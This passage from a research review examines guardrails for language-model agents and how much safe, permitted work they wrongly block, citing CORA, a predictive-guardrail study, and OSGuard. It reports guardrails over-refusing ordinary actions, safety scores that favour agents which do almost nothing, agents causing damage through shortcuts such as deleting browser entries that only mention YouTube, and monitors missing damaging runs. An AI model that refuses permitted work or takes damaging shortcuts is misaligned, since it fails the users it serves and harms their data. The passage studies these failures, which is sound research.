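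The results therefore can't show how well the method would protect people when the list is incomplete or the posterior is wrong. They are also an uncertain guide to how much overcaution to expect elsewhere. A real system would face many more alarming theories, including twins that no permitted action could refute, but it might also have millions of observations instead of 25. The simulation also had no mentor, so it did not test the remedy that Bengio and colleagues suggest.

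Few other experiments test α directly. Cohen and colleagues used a single value, 10⁻¹⁴, in their travel-agency problem. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) describes a planner for surveillance missions that uses something similar to the plausible set. For each location, the planner keeps a set of threat types that remain plausible. It starts with every type on a list, removes types as evidence comes in, and plans for the worst of those left. The planner becomes less cautious as the sets shrink, but like the bandit, it depends on a list written in advance.

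### Guardrails for language-model agents

Practical evidence about how refusals reduce usefulness comes from studies of agents built on large language models. The guardrails in these studies use a single model, rather than a Bayesian plausible set, to assess or predict the effects of a proposed action, and they block the action if those effects are bad enough. Any numerical cut-off applies to the estimated risk, so it corresponds to C, not α.

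*CORA* (2026) assigns a risk score from 0 to 1 to each action that a phone agent proposes, and allows the action only if the score is no higher than a calibrated cut-off. This controls the expected number of harmful actions the agent carries out per step. A guardrail that refused everything would bring that number to zero, so researchers have to measure usefulness separately.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, measured both. Their guardrails use a language model to predict what an action will lead to. The researchers compared agents under three arrangements:

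- no prediction;
- advice, where the agent may ask for a prediction and may ignore it;
- a gate, where the guardrail checks each eligible action and sends blocked ones back for revision.

They tested four models in two environments. HarnessAudit contains digital office tasks with limits on the tools and information an agent may use, and IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks. In the main comparison, the same model acted and made the predictions. These are the HarnessAudit scores, out of 100:

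| Model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, gate | Task completion, no prediction | Task completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate made all four models safer on these tasks, but the loss in task completion varied widely. GLM gained 10 points of safety and lost more than 8 points of task completion, while Gemini gained almost 3 points of safety with no loss in task completion. Advice was less reliable and lowered the safety scores of Qwen and GLM.

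Results were less favourable on the household tasks. With the gate, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20 to 33 per cent for Gemini but fell for the other three models, with the largest drop for GLM, from 28 to 21 per cent. Compared with no prediction, the gate also required about 6.3 times as much text processing per task on HarnessAudit and 3.2 times as much on IS-Bench.

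Poor predictions are part of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues asked seven models to predict, from recorded runs, whether the current action or a later one would break a safety rule. Accuracy was often fairly high even when the models missed many risky actions, because most actions were safe. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a model catches only ten of them, with no false alarms, it is 96 per cent accurate but misses 80 per cent of the risky actions. Several models were much worse at catching risks beyond the current action, although the decline was not steady in every case.

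### Safety scores that reward doing nothing

The most striking result for overcaution came when Zhao and colleagues deliberately reversed the predictions, so that the gate treated actions predicted to be safe as risky and vice versa.

| Model | Safety, normal gate | Safety, reversed gate | Task completion, normal gate | Task completion, reversed gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 90.1 | 82.4 | 13.7 |
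| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 87.4 | 77.3 | 19.8 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 100.0 | 88.2 | 4.7 |

The reversed gate scored higher on safety with every model, although its information was backwards. The safety score subtracts penalties for breaking limits. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few limits, so choosing a guardrail by its safety score alone would favor the broken one.

In another test, the researchers kept the predictor's verdict but replaced its explanation with unrelated text. Qwen's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its task completion fell by 10.5. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a guardrail can improve safety without giving the agent useful explanations. Because the gate still had the original verdicts, this test does not show that they were worthless. The drop in task completion suggests that a useful reason for a refusal helps an agent find an acceptable alternative.

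Better information can sometimes improve both safety and task completion. The researchers also ran proposed actions in a separate copy of the environment and gave the guardrail the observed result instead of a prediction. Gemini's safety score rose to 82.4, ten points higher than with the normal gate, and its task completion score rose slightly to 89.7. Safety scores for Qwen and GLM did not improve. Trying out an action also shows only its immediate result, and agents still broke rules later in the run.

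In one simulated household run, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the first attempt and suggested switching off the strip, which the simulation did not allow. When the agent proposed pouring again, the guardrail scored the risk at 0.45 and allowed it because the cut-off was 0.7. The run then failed its safety check. A cut-off of 0.4 would have stopped the second attempt, but also every harmless action scored between 0.4 and 0.7.

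### Safe actions blocked by mistake

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) measured wrongful refusals more directly. They collected 324 actions proposed by agents that operate a desktop computer, and human annotators labelled each one as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. A guardrail should let through only the allowed actions. Of the 324 actions, 49 came from ordinary runs of OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks. All 49 were appropriate, so any refusal among them was a mistake.

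| Guardrail | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked, out of 49 | Unsafe actions labelled unsafe, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | about 69% |
| GPT 5.1 | 6 | about 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 48% |
| DeAction, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 21% |

The last two rows use the same underlying model in different guardrails. DeAction, which other researchers designed, blocked far fewer ordinary actions than the other guardrail but recognised less than half as many unsafe ones, which looks like a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Gemini did better than both on both measures, so a better judge can avoid part of that trade-off. The last column understates how many unsafe actions the guardrails stopped, because they also blocked those they mislabelled as unrelated.

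Small error rates can add up over a long task. In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's full-task tests, an agent may revise a blocked action twice, and the task ends if the guardrail blocks all three proposals. If a guardrail wrongly blocked 13 in 49 proposals, and its errors were independent, it would block three in a row about 1.9 per cent of the time. Over 20 steps, that would end about 31 per cent of tasks. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since the flaw that makes a guardrail reject one reasonable proposal may make it reject every other reasonable proposal in the same situation.

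The full-task tests used 45 tasks designed so that an easy shortcut would do damage. In one, the user asks the agent to delete the YouTube entries from a browser history that also contains entries that merely mention YouTube. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28 of the tasks safely on its own and caused damage while completing the other 17.

With Gemini as the guardrail, the agent again completed 28 tasks safely, and the number with damage fell to 15. The guardrail turned one damaging run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it. The same guardrail had blocked none of the 49 ordinary actions, yet it missed most of the damaging runs here, which shows a gap between judging single actions and protecting a whole task. These numbers are small and the models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer systems.
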